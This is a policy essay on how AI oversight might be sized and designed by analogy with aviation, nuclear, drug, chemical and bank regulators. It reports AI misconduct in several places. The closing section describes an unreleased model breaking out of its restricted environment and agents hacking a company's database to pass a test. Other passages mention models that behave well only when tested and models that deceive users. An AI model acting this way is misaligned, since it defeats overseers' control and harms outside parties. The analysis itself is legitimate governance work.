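Accidents may matter even more for what a regulator knows than for how many people it employs. Sociologist John Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) makes this argument about airliners. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. No test programme can confirm a rate that low, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate using assumptions about materials, about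 pilots and about which failures are independent. Some of these assumptions turn out to be wrong in ways nobody had reason to suspect.

The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example of a careful test giving a misleading result. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabin walls. The manufacturer had tested a section of cabin for this kind of fatigue, and it had lasted many times longer than the cabins in service did. But engineers had earlier put the same section under extra-high pressure to check its strength, which had toughened the metal around the weak points.

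Downer argues that modern airliners are reliable because manufacturers have kept much the same basic design for decades, airlines have flown it for an enormous number of hours, and investigators have studied the crashes. Each new model differs only modestly from the last, so old lessons still apply. He doubts that industries without this history can become as reliable by copying aviation's paperwork. His main contrast is nuclear power, which has only a few hundred reactors worldwide, with varying designs. Nobody is willing to accept many meltdowns in order to learn from them.

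If Downer is right, an FAA certificate is trustworthy largely because of decades of flying and crashing. A new AI agency could hire as many certification engineers as the FAA and still lack the experience that makes their judgement good. Frontier models do have some of what he thinks is needed. People use them constantly, so common faults come to light quickly, and testers can run a model a million times for far less than it would cost to fly an airliner that often. But their designs aren't stable. A new model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't, and past experience is least useful for judging those new abilities.

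Drug regulation suggests that a regulator can also learn without waiting for disasters. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Clinical trials produce that knowledge by giving a drug to a small number of volunteers and watching them closely. But a trial is acceptable because a bad drug harms only the people who take it, or at worst their children. So for AI, the method suits faults that show up on a small scale, such as bad medical advice, much better than it suits a model that might escape its developer's control.

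### Nuclear power

The United States required licences for private nuclear reactors before it had a privately owned commercial plant. After the Second World War the federal government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended this near-monopoly, mostly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in civilian reactors. The Act let private companies build reactors with a construction permit and then run them with an operating licence, both issued by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons. The AEC issued its first operating licence for a privately owned reactor in August 1957, two years before the country's first privately owned commercial plant was finished.

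So nuclear licensing came before the accidents, although the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown everyone what the technology could do. Licensing also began as a relaxation of the rules, since private companies had previously not been allowed to build power reactors at all. AI companies are already building and selling models, so requiring a licence would take away a freedom they have. Such a requirement would probably be much harder to pass without a disaster.

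Early licensing wasn't necessarily strict. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and one of its commissioners warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might stop the industry from getting started. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run safely there. The AEC's chairman had meanwhile told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, and the commission granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Congress was angry, and in 1957 it required a public hearing on every reactor application and publication of the experts' reports. These rules came nine years before the reactor's accident in 1966, when part of its fuel melted without releasing radiation.

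The AEC's regulators were also short of staff. They numbered 339 in 1964 and 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the period. Other offices, according to the same history, found it convenient to keep them "isolated, limited in size, and overburdened with work". Utilities' orders for reactors then rose sharply, to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. In November 1966 the head of reactor licensing complained that his staff was already "swamped". Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent. Taken literally, those figures mean nearly five times as much work per person. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, or to 37 months by another account.

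An experiment led the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to tighten its rules in 1971. Engineers at a government site in Idaho heated a model reactor core only nine inches long, let its cooling water escape, and switched on the emergency supply. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive, but nobody had predicted it. The AEC at first tried to keep the result quiet, even from Congress. In June it issued new requirements for emergency cooling that forced some plants to run at lower power. Public hearings on the subject then took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

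The following month, a federal appeals court also required the regulators to carry out a full environmental review for each licence. Congress had recently passed a law requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had read it as narrowly as it could, partly because its staff was overloaded, and the court ruled that this made "a mockery of the Act". Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues estimate in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) that the ruling added about two years to the decisions then pending.

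By this time few people trusted the AEC both to promote reactors and to judge their safety. The industry wanted faster licences, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 so did President Nixon, who asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing. Critics and the industry therefore both wanted the two jobs separated, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its account of its origins. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975 with 1,970 people from the AEC's regulatory staff. The American nuclear industry had not yet had an accident that seriously threatened the public.

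The staff figures make it possible to check how much of the growth came after accidents:

| Year | Regulatory staff | Main events since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 339 | – |
| 1971 | 540 | Boom in reactor orders |
| 1975 | 1,970 | Environmental reviews, cooling hearings, creation of the NRC |
| 2005 | about 3,100 | Three Mile Island, more operating plants, new security rules after September 2001 |
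| 2010 | more than 4,000 | Preparation for an expected wave of applications |

The 1971 and 1975 counts may not cover the same jobs, and staff numbers went up and down in the thirty years after 1975. Still, the staff more than tripled between 1971 and 1975, before the country's worst reactor accident, and grew by a little under 60 per cent over the next thirty years, which included the accident. The increase after 2005 came from optimism about new reactors. The NRC's budget rose from $669 million to more than $1 billion in the five years after 2005, but most of the new plants were never built, and from 2014 the agency shrank again.

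### Three Mile Island

The NRC already existed when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened, but the accident influenced what it did. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out of a reactor. Confused by their instruments, the operators cut the emergency cooling to a very low flow, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, very little radiation escaped, and two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident.

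Regulators had been preparing for a different accident. The AEC and then the NRC had assumed that a core would most likely lose its water through a break in a large pipe, and had spent those 135 days of hearings on whether emergency cooling would work. They had paid much less attention to small faults that operators might make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

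The NRC set up an office to study operating data, tightened operator training and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant. It also expanded its new programme of resident inspectors to at least two per site. It shifted its emphasis from licensing new reactors to watching existing ones. By 1987 it was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978.

The industry acted too. Within nine months the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they believed another accident at any one plant could close them all. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other utilities, to examine each plant, and reports the results privately to company executives. Companies tell it things they might not tell a regulator. But INPO couldn't force a stubborn company to change. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of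 Each Other* (1994) how it pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO's criticism then helped push out the company's leaders.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry bodies have been key to better safety in both aviation and nuclear power, and draws lessons for AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Leading developers founded the Forum in 2023 without a major accident to prompt them, but it lacks INPO's advantage of being backed by an agency that can close a plant.

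### When disasters lead to regulation

Three agencies are too few to support a general rule, but a wider literature covers what governments do after disasters. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, collects studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It finds that disasters often open the way for new rules but don't determine what the rules will be, or whether there will be any. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors while France kept nearly all of its own. Much depends on which explanation of the disaster is accepted and which proposals are already in circulation. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this well, since a bill was already pending each time.

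The book starts with crises and traces what followed, so it is better at showing how responses vary than at showing how many regulators were created because of a crisis. Estimating that number would also require counting the agencies created without a disaster, like the AEC's regulatory branch, and the disasters that produced no agency. In 1947, a cargo of fertiliser exploded at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people, far more than Elixir Sulfanilamide or the Grand Canyon collision did. Congress did not create a federal board for chemical accidents until 1990, and that board can investigate but not regulate.

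*Policy Shock* also considers how governments could learn more from disasters, comparing one-off commissions of inquiry, like the one President Carter appointed after Three Mile Island, with permanent investigators like the National Transportation Safety Board. A permanent body has trained staff and a method before an accident happens, and is under less pressure to find a culprit quickly. A government could set up such a body for AI now, without first settling how dangerous the technology is.

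### What the staff numbers measure

An agency's present size therefore reflects more than the hazard it regulates. The NRC's staffing was also shaped by a 1971 court ruling, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the September 11 attacks, and an expected wave of new plants that mostly weren't built. Political pressure can work in the other direction too. In 1998 the NRC changed how it supervised plants after a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third if it didn't.

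The staffing numbers can still serve as a benchmark. Resident inspectors are the best-known legacy of Three Mile Island, and two at each of the roughly 55 US nuclear power sites comes to around 110 people, less than 4 per cent of the NRC's staff of 3,100. The accident's full effect is certainly larger, because the inspectors need support at headquarters and the accident added other work. But it would have to be enormous to account for the staffing gap between the NRC and CAISI.

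Whether to subtract the effect of accidents depends on why accidents increased oversight. If Three Mile Island mostly frightened people, the extra oversight was a response to fear, and a fair benchmark for AI would leave it out. If it revealed that reactors were more dangerous than regulators had believed, the extra oversight corrected a mistake and belongs in the benchmark. There is evidence for both. The accident revealed that small faults could melt a core and that nobody was sharing reports of them. But in a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the stream of new orders distracted them from running their plants safely. The new information seems to have mattered more than the fear, since the NRC kept its resident inspectors and its interest in small faults long after the fear had faded.

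### Normal for its age, or too late?

One reading of this history is that CAISI is roughly as small as one should expect at this stage, because governments usually build safety agencies slowly and then in bursts. CAISI dates from 2023, has no licences to issue, and has had no disaster comparable to the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings. The FDA had eleven doctors reviewing drugs more than two decades after it gained the power to block them, and the AEC had 339 regulators a decade after the 1954 Act.

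The argument that regulators start small and grow after accidents is a reasonable forecast for AI oversight but a weak defence of its present level, because the small agencies of the past were often too small. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators were overwhelmed by applications, and the FDA came close to approving thalidomide. The argument is also incomplete, because the commission had licensing powers before there was a commercial plant to license.

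The opposite reading of this history is that AI regulation should not wait for accidents. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants Congress to make frontier AI developers show that a system is safe before they release it, as it did with drug makers in 1938. The lawyer Andrew Tutt, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, likewise hopes to use the FDA's past crises as "an opportunity to avoid repeating that history". The 1938 law is an awkward model for acting early, since it came after more than 100 deaths, but this supports the argument, because learning from disasters worked for drugs and aircraft when each disaster was limited. The Grand Canyon collision, for example, killed 128 people and left society able to build a better system. If the first serious AI accident could kill millions or be impossible to reverse, there may be no chance to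 learn from it.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely such an accident is and whether smaller ones would come first. People who expect AI to fail in many small ways before it fails in a large one can reasonably hope that a terrible but limited accident, like the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, will prompt a good law. Others fear that a model will behave well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to, and they will see no reason to expect a warning.

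However, governments can act on evidence without waiting for deaths. The AEC tightened its cooling rules because of a test on a nine-inch core. Congress strengthened American drug law after a disaster that mostly happened in other countries, and it broke up the AEC over a conflict of interest. The executive order of June 2026 followed a demonstration of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. Events like these usually lead to smaller changes than an accident does.

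A more troubling objection is that a regulator who acts before the first accident may prepare for the wrong one. Nuclear regulators focused on breaks in large pipes, but a stuck valve and a confusing control panel contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. They had also required a containment building, which didn't depend on correctly predicting how the core would melt, and it held. This is a reason for an AI regulator with little experience to prioritize protections that work against many kinds of failure, such as secure storage of models and a tested way to shut them down, over detailed rules against the failures that seem most likely today.

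## Does AI's general-purpose reach rule the comparison out?

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and people keep finding new uses for it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and frontier AI very likely belongs with them. One model can summarise a patient's records, write software, help an army plan its supplies and keep a lonely person company. A commercial reactor makes heat to generate electricity, an airliner carries people and freight, and a drug is sold to treat particular conditions. The NRC, FAA and FDA therefore know roughly what each product is for and can ask whether it does that safely, whereas nobody could write a complete list of what a frontier model is for.

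No single agency has ever regulated everything about electricity or computing. In the United States, a federal commission oversees the interstate power grid, state commissions set household prices, private bodies write wiring codes, local inspectors enforce them, and the FDA reviews pacemakers. In 1900, there would have been no sensible answer to how many staff a national electricity safety agency should have, and there may be none for an AI agency either.

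AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds two differences between AI and nuclear technology. The first is that nuclear weapons and reactors need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can control, while AI has no ingredient as hard to get. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China. The second difference is that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

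These two points count mainly against an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is what the article is really arguing against. It names the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation standards, among the better precedents for AI. A domestic regulator deals mostly with companies that have offices, lawyers and customers, so it can regulate them without controlling a scarce ingredient. The FDA regulates medicines even though any competent chemist can copy one. The lack of a scarce ingredient matters much more once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run it without the developer.

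### Regulating uses instead

If AI has too many uses for one agency to regulate, each use could be left to the agency that already knows the field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it. They point out that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. They think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI, with a few exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

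Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument about misuse is that a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. If a criminal requests a persuasive email to a company's employee, the same email could be marketing or phishing, depending on what the criminal does before and after, and the model has no access to that context. A developer that blocked all such requests would also block a lot of legitimate work. Email filters and browser warnings are better defences, and they also work against phishing emails that people write by hand. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly focus on restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment.

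The blog post *How should AI be regulated?* relays a related argument from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that holding makers of electric motors legally responsible for every product containing a motor would limit what people could invent with motors. The comparison is good, but it supports only part of the conclusion, because American product law does generally hold a motor maker responsible when the motor itself is defective, whatever appliance it ends up in. Using a model for phishing is like putting a sound motor in a dangerous appliance, but a model that deceives or blackmails its own users is more like a motor that catches fire, and regulating the products built on that model won't fix the defect.

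Regulating uses can also be more burdensome than it sounds. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users when AI materially affected decisions such as those about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an employer might have needed these documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The more uses a technology has, the more situations like this lawmakers have to foresee.

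In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it responds to harms that haven't happened, restricts toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An AI version of the NRC would do badly on the first two criteria. It would do better than current American practice on the third, because Congress would have to create it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

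Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It would include security testing for hospitals and power grids, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and early warning systems. Most of this would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. But it would take money, new laws and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the federal government is bad at all this. So their plan would still need substantial regulatory capacity, though much of it would be outside a single AI regulator, which they oppose.

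### The cost of holding a model back

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against this using the history of beta blockers. The FDA approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying a drug harms the patients who need it, whereas delaying a model holds up medical research, software repairs and everything else people would have used it for.

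The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. This exaggerates the problem, because most of those years are spent finding and testing the compound, and the FDA usually aims to review a finished application within about a year. Still, a year-long review would be far too long for a model that is obsolete by the time the review ends.

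The cost of delaying a new model depends on how much better it is than the one people already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $2 billion a month more than its predecessor. A 30-day review would then cost about $2 billion, and would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Wide reach raises the cost of delay, but it can also increase the damage from a disaster, since a flaw in one widely used model can affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once.

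The argument is strongest against slow review, and one way to speed up review is to hire more reviewers. In the same invented example, hiring enough staff to cut the wait from 30 days to 20 would save about $670 million per model, far more than the extra salaries. This assumes that the wait comes from a shortage of staff, not from tests that take a fixed time. The FDA charges review fees for much the same reason. Anyone who believes that delays to AI are extremely expensive should want any agency that has to review models to be well staffed, though they may reasonably prefer that it had no power to delay them.

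### Limiting the comparison to a few dangers

Nuclear power also looks less bounded if one counts everything connected with it. The NRC regulates radiation safety, but it has no authority to set electricity prices or decide how people use the electricity. An AI agency could have a similarly narrow job, leaving biased hiring tools and bad medical advice to others and focusing on a few catastrophic risks. The usual candidates are help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control.

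*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, when researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such a system to more targeted laws, because its danger is at least foreseeable. They worry that general models may develop dangerous abilities that nobody was looking for.

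A short list of dangers makes the comparison with the NRC much more manageable because it limits which harms and which staff to count. But it shortens the examination less than one might hope, because a model's ability to help with an attack comes from the same general skill in biology or programming that makes it useful. The list may also be incomplete. An agency set up to look for three dangers could miss a fourth, just as nuclear regulators neglected small faults before Three Mile Island.

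The phishing argument is also somewhat weaker here. Good defences exist outside the model for cyberattacks, and some exist for biological attacks. For loss of control, there may be hardly any use of the model to regulate, since the danger could arise during training. Narayanan and Kapoor think this risk is speculative, and expect organisations to notice bad behaviour in low-stakes work before they trust a system with anything important. That expectation is reasonable for obvious failures, but much less so for a model that behaves well when it detects that it is being tested.

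### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than uses or models. Their illustrative wording would apply the rules to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. Large companies' spending changes more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow it without understanding how training works.

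They cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of what goes wrong with rules based on models. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released the same month as the veto, almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many larger models at programming and mathematics because it spent longer working on each answer.

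The number of uses matters less if regulation applies to the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and officials could examine how each one tests its models, guards its secrets and vets its employees without knowing how every customer uses the models. Some risks are visible only at the level of the developer. For example, if a company lets a foreign spy steal a powerful training method, no test of its models would reveal the danger.

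This approach also changes which mature regulator makes the best comparison. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a drug on the shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. But a reactor's safety depends on its operator every day, which is why the NRC shut Peach Bottom when the operators were sleeping on duty. The FAA certifies airlines as well as aircraft. So the NRC and FAA already regulate companies much as this approach would regulate AI developers, and the FDA does so less.

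The spending rule would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, and anyone running a published model on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor say freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If they are right, supervising the largest developers gives everyone else a few months to prepare for a new danger. That is useful, but much less than the NRC achieves by controlling every commercial reactor in the country.

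### Chemicals as a test case

Industrial chemicals have many uses too. The same solvent can be used in paint stripper, a dry-cleaning machine and a semiconductor plant. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gives the EPA responsibility for these chemicals, while drugs, food, cosmetics and pesticides come under other laws. People propose roughly the same division of labour for AI, with one agency for the general product and specialist regulators for particular uses.

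A company that wants to make a new chemical has to notify the EPA, which has 90 days to assess the risk. The agency can then attach conditions that limit people's exposure, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office. It can also issue a "significant new use rule", which requires anyone who wants to use the chemical differently to notify the agency first. Outright refusals are rare. Of the 2,267 notices completed between June 2016 and April 2025, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency approved 777 without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions. Companies withdrew another 466. The agency issued orders blocking the other 23 chemicals, either permanently or until the company supplied more information, and a court later threw out nine of those orders.

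The EPA therefore doesn't need to foresee every use. It judges the likely ones and asks to be notified of others. An AI regulator could try the same approach, but a notice requirement would be much harder to enforce. Putting a chemical to a new use generally takes equipment and a supply of the chemical, whereas a user the developer has never heard of can put a model to a new use by typing one sentence.

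The EPA has also struggled badly with reviewing new chemicals. Before 2016 it made formal findings on about 20 per cent of them and dropped the rest from review, which let them go on sale. Congress then required a finding on every one, which the agency estimated increased its workload about fivefold. From 2017 to 2022 it typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10 per cent of the time. Of 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 complained of delays, which they blamed partly on too few staff and too little expertise. Six said the process gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but this last complaint illustrates how delay can do harm, since the older chemical may be the more harmful one.

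More money hasn't yet cleared the EPA's backlog of new chemicals to review. *B&C's 2026 Forecast for U.S. Federal and International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (Bergeson & Campbell) reports that the EPA received 154 notices of new chemicals in the 2025 fiscal year and completed 135, despite new funding and hires. The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's trade group, found in January that 69 per cent of pending cases had been under review for at least a year. The whole backlog, including requests for exemptions, fell only from 584 cases in January to 571 in June (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The EPA's power to charge companies fees for this work expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

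Reviews of chemicals already on the market have gone no better. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that in the first ten such reviews under the 2016 law, the EPA missed all but one of the deadlines after the opening step. Courts have also slowed the agency. The EPA tried to ban asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. In 2024 it banned the last type still in use, and in mid-2026 an appeals court had yet to rule on a challenge to that ban, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

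TSCA shows that goods with many uses can have a regulator, though the EPA has struggled in that role. It also shows that staffing benchmarks need to account for a regulator's legal duties. Chemicals were about as dangerous and versatile in 2017 as in 2015, yet the EPA needed far more reviewers because the law had changed. Its workload grew with the number of chemicals submitted, several hundred a year, rather than the number of uses. Frontier AI has few developers and far fewer major products, each with a vast number of uses, so an AI agency required to examine every frontier model might cope better than the EPA has. But it could just as easily fail if Congress gave it that duty without the staff to carry it out.

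### Whom to count

AI's wide reach makes some staffing totals nearly meaningless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that CAISI has 50 staff and 30 other federal agencies each have 20 people working on AI in their own fields. American AI oversight then has either 50 people or 650, depending on whom one counts, and the shortfall against any benchmark changes greatly. The other 600 belong in the total if the benchmark is meant to cover every harm from AI, but most of them don't if it covers only catastrophic risks, because somebody who checks lending software for discrimination probably can't tell whether a model would help to build a weapon. Counting everyone also puts the FDA on both sides of the comparison, as a benchmark and as an overseer of AI.

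A model that predicts how changes to a virus affect the antibodies that recognise it could help a vaccine designer prepare for variants that haven't appeared yet. The same predictions could help someone make a virus that evades existing vaccines. The FDA will review any resulting vaccine much as it would if no AI had been involved, and should need few extra staff. It will never see the other project, because the people making the virus won't apply for approval.

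Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and officials would have to check that they do. Testers also need to find out how much a model helps someone without specialist training, and whether its safeguards hold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable one that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker one that has it. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together, so somebody also has to look at the developer as a whole.

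If the model were useful only for making weapons, the government could ban it and wouldn't need many biologists to decide where to draw the line. Because it is also useful for making vaccines, officials need enough expertise to tell the two kinds of work apart, and enough staff to do so without delaying the vaccines. The vaccine use therefore raises the capacity needed and spreads it across the people who test models, supervise developers and check DNA suppliers. A comparison between CAISI and the NRC covers at most the first two groups.

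## Do few developers and fast releases make financial supervisors a closer match?

Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Six is a fair first guess at the number of frontier developers in the country, although Nvidia mostly makes chips, and Microsoft and Amazon train large models but didn't sign. Other counts range from three to ten, depending on how close a company must be to the leading developers to be included. By comparison, the NRC oversees about 55 nuclear power sites, while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises eight banking groups most closely.

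Frontier AI has few developers, and they release new models every few months, while big-bank supervisors are used to overseeing firms that change constantly. The small number of developers and the fast releases both suggest comparing AI regulators with financial supervisors instead of with the NRC, FAA and FDA. But having few firms to oversee reduces the capacity regulators need, while fast releases increase it.

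### Fewer firms, larger teams

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight banking groups, or 120 to 160 people in total. The NRC has about 110 resident inspectors, two per site. The Federal Reserve therefore used slightly more people to watch one-seventh as many organisations. Two well-trained people can get to know a reactor site, which makes electricity with equipment that seldom changes, but a large bank lends, trades and takes deposits through hundreds of companies in dozens of countries.

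A frontier developer probably falls somewhere in between. Giving each of six developers a team as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 90 to 120 people, not counting anyone who tests models. Having fewer developers also does little to reduce the work of testing. For example, designing a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons takes about as much work for one developer as for twenty.

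Having few firms also makes a regulator more dependent on them. The FAA lets engineers at Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency couldn't easily hire enough people like them. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for training requirements about the flight-control program that contributed to both crashes.

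Dependence like this is one source of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees before those of the public. The cause can be material, as when officials hope for a well-paid job at one of those firms, or cultural, because people who spend every day with a firm's staff tend to adopt their views. Having few firms to oversee makes both worse. An AI examiner who wanted to leave government would have perhaps half a dozen obvious employers, all of them firms the examiner had been checking. The pay would also be tempting. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the going rate for a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year.

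The Boeing case also weakens the argument for switching to financial supervisors as the comparison. At least one of the three mature regulators, the FAA, has experience with a concentrated industry, so having few developers is not by itself a reason to discard it.

### Releases and reviews

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by mid-July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Google unveiled three new Gemini models at once in July.

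The mature regulators work on much longer timelines. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within about a year, or eight months if the drug looks like a significant advance. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and the FAA certified it in March 2017, though Boeing spent much of that time on its own design work and tests. The owners of the Vogtle plant waited just under four years for a licence to build and run two new reactors. President Trump's 2025 order directs the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but even in that time OpenAI could release several more models at its 2026 pace.

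How much a delay matters depends on how long the product stays useful. A four-year delay is a tenth of a reactor's initial 40-year licence, while a 30-day review takes up half the interval between releases for a developer that releases a model every two months. This comparison somewhat overstates the damage, because the developer can keep training its next model during the review, though customers must wait for the current one.

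A more basic difficulty is that a model can change after it has passed official testing. The developer may connect it to new tools, let it work longer on each task or loosen a safeguard, so the model in use differs slightly from the one tested. Reactors also change after licensing. Under NRC rules, an operator may alter the plant without permission only if an evaluation shows no more than a minimal increase in the chance or consequences of an accident.

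An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, but applying it would require telling small changes from large ones. Engineers can estimate how a new pump affects the chance of an accident more confidently than anyone can yet estimate how another month of training affects a model's tendency to deceive its users. So the developer would either ask permission for nearly everything or decide for itself which changes were minor.

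The pace is also increasing, at least at one company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that is right, models now improve as much on those tasks during a 30-day review as they used to in 60 days. Real-world work is often not well specified, and the estimate covers only one developer. But METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and other developers use AI in the same way.

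METR could do this work because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate. That may well be a good reason, but a public supervisor would have had a right to see the evidence and could have passed its conclusions to other officials without publishing them.

### Models at work before release

AI helps with research at these companies before the public can buy it. In April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, and that some would never be released. Companies have a motive to use AI internally first, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff, and the first company to automate their work may pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues, most of them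 at the safety organisation Apollo Research, worried that a model with hidden goals might help build its successors, or that a company might gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

Two incidents in 2026 made the first worry more plausible. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction was to post them on GitHub, a public website for code, but OpenAI was running the model in an environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, broke out and posted the results. OpenAI paused its use of the model and built new safeguards. Pringle (2026) recounts another incident in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, in which OpenAI agents hacked into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass a test they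 were taking. An official who started work 30 days before a public release might have arrived too late for either incident.

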